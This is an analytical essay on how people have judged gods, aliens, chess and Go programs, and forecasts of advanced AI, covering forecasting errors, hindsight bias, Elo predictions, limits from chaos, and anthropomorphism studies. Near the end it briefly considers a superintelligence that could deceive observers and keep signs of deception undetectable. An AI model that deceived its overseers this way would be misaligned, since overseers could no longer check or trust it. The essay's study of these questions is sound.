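# How people have judged minds and technologies superior to their own, and the biases that distort expectations of advanced AI

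## The question and the evidence that bears on it

For as long as there have been written records, people have judged minds and technologies superior to their own, including gods, the supposed inhabitants of other planets, foreigners who arrived with better ships and weapons, and more recently computers. Some of those judgements were badly wrong, including a recent one about mathematics. In December 2024 the research group AI Impacts asked over 1,000 AI researchers when AI would solve a long-standing open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million each since 2000. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) gives the median answer as about 2054. On September 8, 2026, about 28 years before that date, OpenAI published a solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes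 problem, proving that the standard equations of fluid flow can break down. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that around 10,000 AI agents reached the proof in 88 hours, and that it took another 17 to put it into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), Konstantin Kakaes ranked it as by far the most important proof yet from an AI model.

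The event arguably doesn't quite match the question. In the survey's previous round, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), the milestone was for AI to solve a problem from a list "without more input from humans". OpenAI's staff moved agents onto Navier–Stokes after a related problem was solved, and passed the most useful findings from one group of agents to another. This difference does little to excuse a forecast that was nearly three decades too late. Other forecasts were closer but also too late. The median forecast of fourteen users answering Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) was December 2033, for a stricter version that also required publication in a journal. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert on a panel of 339 gave a 60% chance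 that AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium problem by 2040. Todd's estimate was 7% by the end of 2027.

One event can't show that people underrate AI in general. However many people failed to predict it, they were all wrong about the same thing, largely on the same information, so their answers are closer to one observation than to a thousand. Finding out whether the error is systematic means asking whether people err in a consistent direction when they judge a mind or a technology superior to their own, and if they do, whether that is any guide to advanced AI.

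### Terms

A *superintelligence* is a mind that far outperforms the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. It would have to outdo the best physicists and negotiators as well as the best chess players, so a program that only plays chess better than any person isn't one. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" in much the same terms and thought it more likely than not to appear before the end of the century (cited in Muehlhauser 2016, a study of past AI forecasts).

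A *bias* is a tendency to err in one direction, unlike a single mistake or random error. For example, a bathroom scale that reads two kilos heavy every morning is biased, but random errors of two kilos in either direction would only make it unreliable.

*Anthropomorphism* is attributing human traits, limits or motives to something non-human without sufficient evidence. Aliens and robots in fiction are the standard example. *Plenty of Room Above Us* points out that they are mostly humans with big eyes or green skin. *Anthropocentrism* is treating the human way of thinking, or the human level, as the standard for all minds without justification, such as assuming that machine ability will level off at about the human level. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, treat both as risks in testing language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. A tester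 can be too eager to see human capacities in a model, or can refuse to recognise a real capacity because it works differently from the human one. A tester can also miss a capacity because of a practical detail of the test. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) mentions a model that couldn't answer a test about other people's false beliefs in the required format, although the probabilities it assigned to the possible answers suggested that it had the relevant ability.

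*Self-flattery* means judging in a way that preserves a good opinion of oneself, one's group or one's species. *Self-related motivational aspects of hindsight bias in soccer athletes* reports that every footballer questioned an hour before a match expected his own side to win. The philosopher Cameron Buckner coined "anthropofabulation" for the species-wide version. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) explains the term as assessing non-human performance against an inflated idea of human competence.

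Anthropomorphism and self-flattery can each lead people to overestimate or underestimate AI. Someone who anthropomorphises a chatbot may credit it with an understanding it lacks, or may assume that it gets tired and bored as a clerk would. Self-flattery could lead a chess master to underrate a program and its programmer to overrate it. So demonstrating a bias in an experiment isn't enough to determine which way to adjust a forecast.

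### Four things to misjudge

People judging a superior mind can be wrong about how capable it is, how soon it will arrive, what it wants, or how it works, and they can be right about one of these while wrong about another. In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. He was right about the capability but some thirty years early about the date, since IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov only in 1997. Many AI scientists of Simon's time were also wrong about how such a machine would work. According to a history that Muehlhauser quotes, they believed that anyone who got to the essence of great chess would have got to the core of human intellectual behaviour, but Deep Blue could only play chess.

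*Futurism's Track Record*, an essay based on wide reading in old technology predictions, describes a similar split. The essay says that educated common opinion has almost always massively underestimated what would become feasible, while futurists have been far more accurate about feasibility but often expected things too soon. It adds that nobody has shown much ability to foresee long-term social consequences. These are impressions rather than the results of a systematic survey. If they are roughly right, whether people overestimate or underestimate new technology depends on who is judging and on whether they are judging what it will be able to do or when it will arrive.

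Beliefs about what a superior mind wants are the hardest to check. Researchers can compare beliefs about its capability with its results, and beliefs about when it will arrive with the actual date. But nobody can check a belief about its motives until it exists and has had chances to act on them, and even then its behaviour may fit several motives equally well. Beliefs about how it works fall somewhere in between, because researchers can examine the inner workings of a program but not those of a god.

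### Four bodies of evidence

The available evidence comes from four places, each of which can stand in for part of the problem.

- Imagined superior beings, such as gods and the inhabitants of other planets. People were free to attribute almost anything to these, so the results give a fair idea of what the imagination supplies by default, especially about a greater mind's motives and its likeness to a human one. They are poor evidence on accuracy, since people mostly had nothing to check the picture against.
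- Encounters between societies of unequal technology. The stronger party was real, and a wrong guess about its power or its intentions could cost lives. These cases can't stand in for a gap in intelligence, because both sides were human.
- Game-playing machines. Here people faced something that really did beat the best humans at a demanding mental task, again and again, with the score written down. They are the best stand-in for how experts judge a machine while it is overtaking them. The superiority is very narrow, though.
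- Scored forecasts of AI progress. Forecasters committed themselves to numbers in advance, and the outcomes are known. These come closest to the actual subject, but they cover capability and timing and have little to offer on motives, and they concern systems that fall short of superintelligence.

All of these are proxies, because no one has yet dealt with a mind superior in every respect. Todd thinks AI is arguably already beyond the human level in mathematics. But *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), which discusses the Navier–Stokes result, still treats AI surpassing people across all cognitive tasks as something that may eventually happen. The proxies have different weaknesses, so an error that people made about gods, foreign fleets and Go programs is less likely to be a quirk of any one case. It could still come from how people remember, select and compare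 the cases.

### Three traps in reading the record

Early AI research has a reputation for wild promises, but people tend to retell the most memorable errors. When Muehlhauser traced the best-known promises to their original sources, some looked much less wild. Simon did write in 1960 that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". But the passage was about comparative advantage, and Simon went on to expect that people would keep a range of jobs, including some manual work in rough surroundings and some face-to-face service. In 1970 Life magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, as promising a machine of average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky vehemently denied having said it, and the article contained other careless errors, such as calling Alan Turing "Ronald". People much less often mention a 1972 survey of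 67 British and American computer scientists, in which 27% expected AI at the adult human level within 20 years and 42% thought it would take more than 50.

The early optimists still expected human-level AI too soon. Most of the 1972 respondents expected it by 2022, and Good had guessed 1978 when he wrote in 1962. The popular version of the story seems to be right that these forecasts were too early, but wrong about how early they were.

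The 2054 forecast could easily become the next such story. In the 2023 round of the survey, Grace and colleagues asked researchers when AI would be able to do each of 39 tasks, and the researchers put the Millennium-type problem furthest off, at 27 years. The task with the latest date can be early by the most years, so anyone looking for the worst miss on the list has a good chance of picking this one. Choosing the forecasters before looking at their results partly solves this problem. Luu's *Futurist predictions* did this by using Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, although choosing people by fame is also selective. Vague wording is harder to fix. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) tried to learn from past forecasts that looked ten or more years ahead, and found that they were often too imprecise to judge.

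Once people know how something turned out, they tend to give that outcome a higher probability than they would have given it beforehand. Psychologists call this hindsight bias and test for it in two ways. In a memory design, participants make a prediction, learn the result, and then try to recall what they predicted. In a hypothetical design, participants learn the result first and then say what they would have predicted without it. Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler (2022), in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, found the effect in both designs within a single experiment. *Complexity in simulation-based education* cites a count of over 800 articles on the bias and lists findings across age groups, cultures and fields as different as elections and accident investigation.

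Hindsight bias isn't uniform, however. In *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, participants' memories of what they had expected shifted towards the outcome, but they rated that outcome as less foreseeable and less inevitable than they had before it happened. The memory shift matters most for a historical record, because it makes people's recollections of what they expected of a machine weak evidence. A dated forecast is much better.

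Hindsight can also change how hard the machine's task appears to have been. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026) concerns an AI's refutation of a conjecture in geometry. A mathematician writing in it bets that AI will soon solve many problems that people "will find hard to explain away as easier than expected with hindsight", and seems to assume that people usually do explain such results away. Hindsight can also favor critics of AI. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked the early optimism about AI while it was still in fashion, and he looks prescient now. Muehlhauser tried to imagine reading Dreyfus at the time and guessed that the critique would have been persuasive, but he was not confident.

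The answer can also depend on the choice of reference class, the set of past cases used to predict a new one. Someone who compares today's AI forecasts with earlier promises about AI will expect disappointment, while someone who compares them with technologies that respectable opinion once dismissed will expect to be surprised. Neither comparison is unreasonable. In *The track record of futurists seems fine*, Holden Karnofsky looked at long-range predictions by three science fiction writers and considered their record decent overall. Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke each got about half right, and Robert Heinlein closer to 35%. *Dan Luu futurist prediction methods and accuracy* summarizes Luu's verdict on a longer list of futurists as "overall quite bad". Karnofsky and Luu probably disagree partly about standards, since being right half the time is impressive for bold predictions fifty years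 out but poor for safe ones.

Studies of AI forecasts have reached different conclusions. Todd scored 18 months of forecasts and found that almost everyone expected slower progress than occurred, most of all the general public and superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate forecasts on mostly short-range political and economic questions). Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers mainly junior AI professionals who expected human-level AI by 2040. Their median forecast was mostly accurate on tests related to AI research. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023) mentions a July 2021 analysis of 64 resolved questions, which found weak and inconclusive signs that forecasters expected faster progress than occurred. The studies covered different people, years and questions, so all of these findings could be correct.

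A single survey can produce very different forecasts depending on how it words the question. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns of this framing effect, and also that expert surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about their field. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers when unaided machines would outperform humans at every task, and others when machines would do so in every occupation. The questions are close to equivalent, but the researchers gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. If machines reach that level in the late 2040s, someone scoring the survey could judge the researchers about right or far too slow, depending on which question they use.

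## What can be predicted about a mind more capable than one's own

The surveys of AI researchers asked when machines would reach a given level of ability. Predicting what a machine far above the human level would do is a different problem, and some writers have thought it impossible. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, once submitted a story about a superhuman mind to the editor John Campbell, who rejected it in a letter that began "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in an online reference work on AI, quotes the letter from Vinge's own account. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) wrote that more and more science fiction writers felt "an opaque wall across the future" because their most careful extrapolations soon ended in something unknowable.

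The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky and others have since narrowed this into a claim that is easier to defend. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* limits it to predicting exact moves in tasks too complicated for perfect play. Suppose someone could predict, without a computer's help, where Deep Blue would move in any position. That person could play as well as Deep Blue by making the same moves. So anyone who plays worse than Deep Blue can't predict all its moves.

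The result of the game is much easier to predict than the moves. In his 2008 essay *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky imagines Garry Kasparov playing an ordinary grandmaster, "Mr. G". Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell the two apart by their moves, and would guess the same move for either of them in any position. Believing that Kasparov is better therefore doesn't help him predict the moves, but it raises the probability he gives to final positions in which Kasparov has won.

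### The chess formula

Chess players have a formula for this kind of prediction. The World Chess Federation, FIDE, rates players by a system that Arpad Elo devised. If players A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, then A's expected score is

E = 1/(1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where a win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. Equal players expect 0.5 each. A lead of 400 points makes the exponent −1, so E is 1/1.1, or 0.91. A lead of 800 points makes it −2, and E is 1/1.01, or 0.99. The only inputs are two numbers that summarise past results, so someone who doesn't know how a knight moves can still do the calculation.

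The formula is roughly right. *The Elo rating system* (Sonas, 2011) compared it with 1.54 million games from 2007 to 2010. The table shows some of those results alongside the formula's predictions.

| Favourite's lead in points | Expected score | Actual score | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | 0.74 | about 0.70 | 4,642 |
| 240 | 0.80 | about 0.76 | 3,180 |
| 400 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 836 |
| 700 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 53 |

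Favourites with moderate leads did slightly worse than their ratings implied, and Sonas concluded that the ratings exaggerated real differences in strength by about a fifth. *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations* (Milvang, 2024) reports that FIDE compressed its ratings in March 2024 so that they would match results again. An expected score also differs from a probability of winning, because a draw counts as half a point. An average score of 0.91 over 100 games could mean 91 wins and 9 losses, or 82 wins and 18 draws.

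The same lead in Elo rating can produce slightly different results for people and for chess programs. Berg, in *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess*, found that weaker human players did somewhat better against much stronger ones than the Elo formula predicts, while among programs rated above 2,900, the weaker ones did somewhat worse than predicted.

Unpredictable moves are not the same as random ones, as a thought experiment on Arbital shows. A human chess player writes down, for every position, how likely Deep Blue is to make each legal move. A second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random with those probabilities. The player's forecast for each turn is the same for both programs, yet the player should expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. If RandomBlue makes a move the player thought very unlikely, the move is probably a blunder. If Deep Blue makes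 one, it has probably calculated that the move is better than those the player preferred, so the player should expect to lose sooner. The player can expect different results from the same forecasts because no human can work out what those probabilities imply for a whole game.

### What the prediction needs

*Belief in Intelligence* gives a second example, in which a friend drives a visitor to the airport through a city that the visitor doesn't know. The visitor can't predict a single turn but is confident of arriving, because they believe that the friend wants to get there, plans well enough and knows the city. People can make the same kind of prediction about much simpler systems. Someone who sets a thermostat to 20°C can predict tonight's temperature without knowing when the heating will come on.

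In chess, the prediction that the stronger player will win depends on a known goal, a measured gap in skill and a game in which skill decides the result. The prediction can fail if any of these is missing.

When a grandmaster lets a six-year-old win to keep the child interested, a 2,000-point rating lead doesn't help predict who will win. Even an observer who knew that the grandmaster would get the result they wanted couldn't predict it without knowing what they wanted. People may still be able to recognise competence without knowing the goal. Arbital describes a hypothetical case in which people find a giant alien machine full of metal pipes and superconducting cables. They could infer that its builders had found an efficient way to move energy, without knowing what the energy was for.

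Thousands of recorded games show the gap in skill, but no such record exists for a superintelligence. A superintelligence would by definition win almost any intellectual contest with a human, so predicting that it would win adds little to the definition. Whether any particular machine fits that definition is uncertain.

Skill also has to affect the result. In noughts and crosses, two careful players always draw, so a superintelligence could do no better than draw against a careful ten-year-old. Chess between the strongest programs may be approaching a similar state. In Berg's data, evenly matched programs drew between 46% and 84% of their games, and they drew more often as their ratings rose. This pattern suggests, but doesn't prove, that perfect chess is a draw. If it is, no future program can gain an 800-point lead over one that already plays almost perfectly.

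### Limits on any intelligence

Some tasks are so hard that even a more capable mind would do little better at them. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, written for AI Impacts, Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue that even a mind with unlimited computing power would be bad at predicting chaotic systems, because small uncertainties in them grow exponentially.

*You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) considers a ball bouncing between three round disks, each with a radius R of 2 cm, which stand L = 5 cm apart. If the ball is slightly off its expected line when it hits a disk, the curved surface sends it away at a slightly different angle. By the time it reaches the next disk, the error has grown by a factor of at least 2L/R, which is 5. After N bounces, it is at least 5^N times its original size. An error the width of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ metres, becomes 2.4 cm after 12 bounces,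 and the ball may then miss the next disk. Quantum mechanics prevents anyone from placing the ball much more precisely than that. Someone who can place it to within a tenth of a millimetre can predict about three bounces, and a millionfold improvement in precision adds only about nine more.

Commenters on *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* objected that a limit on prediction doesn't have to limit skill. As Heninger also notes, professional players mostly avoid the chaotic part of the table by catching the ball on the flippers and sending it up ramps that return it to them. One commenter added that experts can keep a ball in play for days. Commenters also cited the plasma in a fusion reactor, which would disperse within milliseconds without constant correction by fast control systems. The objection seems right. The pinball calculation rules out plans that depend on a long chain of chaotic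 events with nobody intervening, but most plans don't depend on such a chain.

A superintelligence would also only need to outdo people, who are bound by the same physics. A commenter on *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* imagined an AI equivalent to ten trillion unusually capable people working together at 100 times human speed. Such an AI would be far from omniscient but still vastly more capable than humanity. Greater intelligence can't make up for every handicap, though. For example, even a perfect Go player would lose to an average one who started with enough extra stones.

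People may also be wrong about where a limit lies. Heninger and Johnson wrote that weather simulations become useless after about ten days, and meteorologists have long put the theoretical limit at around two weeks. In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) adjusted the starting conditions of GraphCast, an AI weather model, for 732 forecasts covering 2020. This cut the average error at ten days by 86%, and in a subset of cases some skill lasted beyond 30 days. However, they made the adjustments using the weather that followed, which forecasters cannot know in advance. The same starting conditions improved a different AI model's forecasts by at most 21%.

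Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* that AI weather models of this type generally lack the butterfly effect, the very rapid growth of tiny disturbances that physics-based models reproduce. It is therefore doubtful that these models can show how far ahead the real atmosphere is predictable. There is very likely a limit, but researchers still disagree about how far ahead it lies.

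### "I can see no way, so there is none"

People who accept that they can't predict a superior mind's moves may still feel able to rule some out. They may conclude that a machine can't do something because they see no way to do it, or that it won't want something because they see no reason it would. Philosophers of religion have examined this inference closely because believers credit God with a mind far greater than the human one, and the logic is the same whether or not God exists.

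William Rowe's *The Problem of Evil and Some Varieties of Atheism* (1979) describes a fawn that is horribly burned in a forest fire and lies in agony for several days before dying. As far as anyone can see, an all-powerful, all-knowing being could have prevented this suffering without losing some greater good or allowing something equally bad. A wholly good being would have done so. Rowe argued that it is reasonable to believe that some suffering of this sort is pointless, and therefore reasonable to believe that no all-powerful, all-knowing and wholly good being exists. He didn't claim to have proved that the fawn's suffering was pointless.

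Stephen Wykstra replied in 1984 that not seeing something is evidence that it isn't there only when one would probably see it if it were. Someone who glances into a garage and sees no car can conclude that there isn't one, but seeing no spiders is almost no evidence that there are none. Wykstra suggested that God's wisdom might exceed ours about as much as an adult's exceeds a one-month-old baby's, and a baby would miss most of its parents' reasons.

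The condition is easy to put in terms of probability. Let d be the chance of seeing a reason if there is one, and assume that people never see reasons that aren't there. When someone looks and sees none, Bayes' rule gives

new odds of a reason = old odds × (1 − d)

If the odds start out even, a d of 0.95 lowers the probability of a reason from 50% to about 5%, while a d of 0.1 lowers it only to 47%. Wykstra's wording requires that one would *probably* notice the difference, which roughly means a d above one half. The formula is more favorable to Rowe, since any d above zero lowers the probability at least a little. Rowe can also point to an enormous number of cases, but they aren't independent, because whatever hides the reason in one case may well hide it in the others.

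Rowe replied to Wykstra that God's existence alone gives no reason to expect the reasons for suffering to be hidden. God could allow suffering for the sake of goods that people would recognise, perhaps soon afterwards. The disagreement is therefore largely about the size of d, and it is hard to see how anyone could measure d for a being that nobody can examine.

We have more evidence about machines, and d varies with the subject. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, gives the example of a novice playing a strong chess program. The novice can't imagine everything the program might do on the board, so seeing no threat there is weak evidence of safety. But the novice knows that the program won't reach out and upset the board. The program's skill at chess doesn't reduce d for that question.

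Experts can also misjudge d. According to Hassanzadeh and colleagues, meteorologists long doubted that anyone could forecast the weather skilfully from past data alone, and one estimate was that it would take about 10^30 years of records. AI models trained on about 40 years of data now beat the best physics-based models on many common measures. The estimate seems to come from a calculation of how long the atmosphere would take to nearly repeat itself. If so, it was a sound objection to forecasting by finding a near-identical day in the past, but people took it as an objection to learning from data in general.

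Failing to see a way to do something can't make it more likely that a way exists, because the factor (1 − d) is never greater than 1. Someone who gave a feat a 1% chance beforehand, and whose d is close to zero, should still give it about 1%. Some claims of impossibility also don't depend on failing to see a way. Heninger's limit of 12 bounces comes from geometry and quantum mechanics, and a cleverer reader would get the same answer.

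Critics of Wykstra object that his reply would justify scepticism about everything. Bruce Russell argued in a 1996 essay that if God may have unknown reasons for allowing terrible suffering, God may also have unknown reasons for deceiving people about the age of the Earth. Michael Almeida and Graham Oppy argued in 2003 that the reply also undermines ordinary moral reasoning, because a bystander who could easily rescue the fawn would have to wonder whether some hidden good depended on its death.

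The formula shows why this objection is hard to answer. A sufficiently powerful deceiver would keep d near zero for every question, so looking for signs of deception would be useless, and only low prior odds could justify trusting what one sees. But anyone who says that God's reasons are beyond human judgement will struggle to justify those low odds. Anyone who imagines a superintelligence with unlimited powers and unknowable motives has the same problem, because such a being is compatible with any possible observation. People can do better with an actual machine, because they can find out how its makers trained it, what it has access to and how it has behaved before.

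### Whether people could understand any explanation

The physicist David Deutsch rejects the comparison with a baby. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that people are "universal explainers", able in principle to understand anything that any mind can understand. He bases this partly on computing, where a universal computer can run any program that another computer can, given enough time and memory. He thinks the human capacity to create explanations is universal in a similar way. A superior mind could still be faster or hold more in memory, but people can make up for both with computers and written notes. Deutsch argues that if some truths remained out of reach even then, the world would not be explicable, and that believing this amounts to an appeal to the supernatural.

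Vinge had taken the opposite side in 1993. He called a merely faster mind "weakly superhuman" and doubted that a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years, would ever arrive at a human insight. Deutsch can reply that people have already crossed the threshold of being able to create explanations, which dogs can't do. The comparison with dogs therefore doesn't show whether there is another threshold above the human one.

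The step from computing to understanding is the doubtful part of Deutsch's argument. A reader's comment on *Vinge's Principle* points out that someone could work through Deep Blue's calculations on paper to predict its moves exactly. But they could follow every instruction correctly without understanding why the move was good. It is also unclear whether every possible advantage comes from speed and memory. *Plenty of Room Above Us* adds that a machine could inspect and edit its own way of thinking, which people can barely do. Deutsch could answer that people can also study and improve their methods, though much more slowly.

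Even if Deutsch is right, the predictions about who wins would stay the same. IBM put Deep Blue's speed at about 200 million positions a second. A person who needed a minute for each position would take about 380 years to cover one second of its work. Vinge imagined a mind a million times faster than its keepers, which would have about 19,000 years to think in one of their weeks. An opponent with that advantage would be unpredictable in practice, even if people could grasp its ideas. Deutsch's view therefore gives little reason to raise d when someone has an afternoon to look for a way and the machine has the equivalent of centuries.

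Deutsch's view would matter more for understanding a superior mind's decisions afterwards than for predicting them. It implies that no plan or proof is permanently beyond human understanding, so a reason that nobody could have foreseen might become clear once someone explained it. People could then, in principle, check the mind's explanations instead of taking them on trust. How often they could do so in practice would depend on how long the explanations were and how much time people had.

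## How people have pictured gods and the inhabitants of other planets

In the sixth century BC, the Greek poet and philosopher Xenophanes remarked that if horses and cattle had hands and could draw, each would draw gods that looked like themselves. He noted that the Ethiopians gave their gods dark skin and snub noses, while the Thracians gave theirs blue eyes and red hair. He also complained that Homer and Hesiod had the gods stealing, committing adultery and deceiving one another. Xenophanes believed in a supreme god who was unlike mortals in body or thought and who moved everything by thinking, without moving from place to place. But he still described this god as seeing and hearing.

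His remark about looks is fairly easy to test. For *The faces of God in America*, researchers showed 511 American Christians hundreds of pairs of slightly different faces, asked which in each pair looked more like God, and averaged the chosen faces. Younger participants pictured a younger God, and more attractive participants pictured a more attractive one. But women pictured a God just as masculine as the men did, so they weren't simply picturing themselves. Centuries of paintings of God as a bearded father are a likely reason.

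Few believers would defend such a picture as a literal likeness, so it reveals little about how they think a god's mind works. Researchers have had to use less direct methods to study that.

### What students professed and what they remembered

Many modern believers would say that Xenophanes' complaint doesn't apply to them, because their God has no body and no limits. The psychologists Justin Barrett and Frank Keil suspected that people describe God this way when asked about theology, but otherwise think of God as more human. *Conceptualizing a Nonnatural Entity* (Barrett and Keil, 1996) compared these two ideas of God in the same students.

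Eighteen students filled in a questionnaire about what God is like, assuming that God exists. All but one agreed that God knows everything, and the same number agreed that God can read minds and can do several mental tasks at once. All eighteen said that God doesn't need to be near something to see it. Of the sixteen who answered a question about where God is, twelve chose "everywhere" and none chose one place at a time.

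The students also listened to eight recorded stories of about 100 words each, in which God did something. After each story they answered three questions meant to distract them, such as whether the author was a man or a woman. They then heard statements and had about two seconds to mark whether each one was in the story. Of the 66 statements, 44 were about ordinary details. The other 22, the "God items", suggested that God had some human limit or habit that the story hadn't mentioned, so the correct answer was always no.

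In one story, a boy swimming alone in a rocky river gets his leg trapped between two rocks, thinks he will drown and starts to pray. God is answering another prayer elsewhere in the world at the time, but before long God pushes one of the rocks and the boy gets free. One of the God items was that God had just finished answering another prayer when God helped the boy. The story doesn't say this, and a God who can do many things at once could have helped the boy while still answering the other prayer.

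The students were right about 86.2% of the ordinary statements but only 38.8% of the God items, which is worse than chance. Students who remembered the ordinary details well did hardly any better than the others on the God items. The participants included Christians, Jews, Hindus and Buddhists as well as many atheists and agnostics, and there was no obvious difference between those who believed in a god and those who didn't.

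But the scoring was strict. In one story, a girl returns a baby bird to its nest, and God is aware of this and pleased. Agreeing that God was pleased by *seeing* her do it counted as an error, because an all-knowing God wouldn't need to look. In another story, a woman lost in a cave prays aloud and God moves a stone to show her the way out. Agreeing that God *heard* her prayer also counted as an error, although plenty of people who think God has no ears would say that God hears prayers. The 38.8% figure therefore probably overstates how human the students' idea of God was.

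Loose wording can't explain everything, because students also added human limits that nobody had suggested. Barrett and Keil asked 13 other students to rewrite four of the stories in their own words. Of the 52 versions, 26 added a detail that made God more human, and only two added one that made God less human. In one of the original stories, God is listening to two birds when a jet lands, and the birds can't hear each other over the noise. One student wrote that "the noise was so loud God couldn't hear the birds".

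### A supercomputer called Uncomp

The stories could have made any character seem human. To test this, Barrett and Keil gave 15 students the same stories with God replaced by "Uncomp", a supercomputer that the United Nations had built by the year 4093 to keep the peace. Uncomp consisted of microscopic disks covering every square centimetre of the Earth. It could sense everything, read minds, move objects from a distance and do many things in many places at once. It had no central processor and never moved. The students heard this description twice and then took a quiz on it, and 14 of the 15 got every question right.

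They then got 49.1% of the Uncomp items right, better than the 38.8% for God but still poor compared with 81.5% for the ordinary items. Some remembered Uncomp moving, minutes after they had correctly answered that it couldn't. Of these results, the Uncomp one is the most relevant to advanced AI, because the students had just learned exactly how a superhuman machine differed from a person, and many didn't use what they had learned.

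Another 15 students spent ten minutes writing about their own beliefs before they heard the stories about God. They had to say, for example, whether God could prevent a flood, work on a crossword puzzle and listen to a thousand people's prayers at the same time. This reminder of their beliefs raised accuracy on the God items to 47.3%.

In a second study, 81 students had the printed stories in front of them and unlimited time. One group read about Mog, Beebo and Swek, three invented beings "from another dimension of existence", and could look back at a description of the beings' powers at any point. The table shows each group's accuracy on the God items divided by its accuracy on the ordinary ones, so 100% means equal accuracy on both.

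| Main character | Conditions | Adjusted accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| God | From memory | 45.1% |
| God | From memory, after writing about their beliefs | 54.9% |
| Uncomp | From memory | 59.9% |
| Superman | Story in view | 46.1% |
| God | Story in view, told to think of God as "radically different from a human" | 55.9% |
| God | Story in view | 62.2% |
| God | Story in view, after rating God's powers | 76.6% |
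| Mog, Beebo and Swek | Story and description in view | 92.5% |

Telling students that God is radically different from a human didn't help, perhaps because it gave them nothing specific to use. A list of particular differences that they could consult while reading almost eliminated the errors. But each group in the second study had only 15 to 17 students, so the smaller differences in the table could easily be due to chance. The results for God and Superman, for example, did not differ significantly.

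### Whether the stories caused the errors

The historian of religion Peter Westh thinks the students were mostly just reading well. In *Anthropomorphism in God concepts* (2011), he points to the sentence in the story of the drowning boy which says that *though* God was answering another prayer far away, God responded *before long*. "Though" makes sense here only if answering one prayer would normally delay the answer to another, and "before long" suggests that the boy had to wait. Whatever their own beliefs, competent readers would conclude that the author had in mind a God who takes prayers in turn. One of the students who rewrote the stories seems to have read it this way, remarking that the story suggested God could listen to only one prayer at a time.

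Westh's explanation works best for Uncomp. The students had never heard of it, so they had no everyday idea of it to fall back on, yet they still made many errors. The wording also explains why students in the second study kept making errors about God with the text in front of them and no time limit. Barrett and several other scholars have since attributed the errors to mental effort, arguing that people fall back on a simpler, more human God when they have to think quickly. That argument is hard to reconcile with the second study's results.

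The explanation is less convincing for the gap between God and the three invented beings, because the stories used the same wording for both. Westh replies that the description of Mog, Beebo and Swek was a strong hint in the opposite direction, and that the questions about God's powers were a weaker one. This is possible, but the students who rated God's powers agreed with 80% of the superhuman ones on average, and those who agreed with more of them didn't do noticeably better on the stories. They seem to have held the right beliefs without applying them to the stories.

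Westh suggested repeating the experiment without the misleading words, and expected students to make fewer errors but still make some, which seems reasonable. On either explanation, a story about a being can be enough to make people reason as if it had human limits, even when they sincerely say it has none. How strongly they do this probably also depends on their background. *Dimensional Structure of and Variation in Anthropomorphic Concepts of God* reports that Protestants and Muslims described God in less human terms than did Catholics and people with no religious affiliation.

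### Whose opinions God shares

People may also attribute their own opinions to God. The psychologist Nicholas Epley and his colleagues tested this in seven studies, published as *Believers' estimates of God's beliefs are more egocentric* (2009). In the first four, participants gave their own views on subjects such as abortion, the death penalty and the Iraq War, and estimated the views of God and of other people, including the average American, Bill Gates and George W. Bush. According to *Creating God in one's own image* (Yong, 2009), the participants were commuters at a Boston train station, university students and 1,000 adults from a nationally representative database. In every sample, participants' own views were closer to those they attributed to God than to those they attributed to anyone else.

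This could mean that believers get their opinions from their religion, so Epley's team changed people's opinions to see whether their estimates of God's opinions would change too. They gave 145 volunteers either a strong argument for affirmative action and a weak one against it, or the reverse. Those who read the strong argument in favour became more supportive, and also thought God more likely to be in favour. In another study, 59 people wrote and delivered a speech about the death penalty, some of them arguing against their own position. Their views shifted towards the speech they had given, and so did their estimates of God's views. Their estimates of other people's views didn't shift as consistently.

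In the last study, 17 people answered similar questions in a brain scanner. A region associated with thinking about oneself was about as active when they considered God's opinions as when they considered their own, and less active when they considered the average American's. This fits the other results but adds little, because the group was small and activity in the same region doesn't show that people were reasoning the same way.

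Epley's results in the opinion studies may owe as much to consistency as to self-centredness. Someone who thinks that the death penalty is wrong, and that God is right about everything, has to conclude that God thinks it is wrong. If a good argument changes their mind about the death penalty, they have to change their mind about God's view as well. Nobody has to think that Bill Gates is right about everything, so the same argument needn't change what they think he believes. Either way, believers who check their opinions against what they think God believes will mostly find that the two agree. The same would be true of anyone who tried to settle a moral question by imagining what a much wiser machine would conclude.

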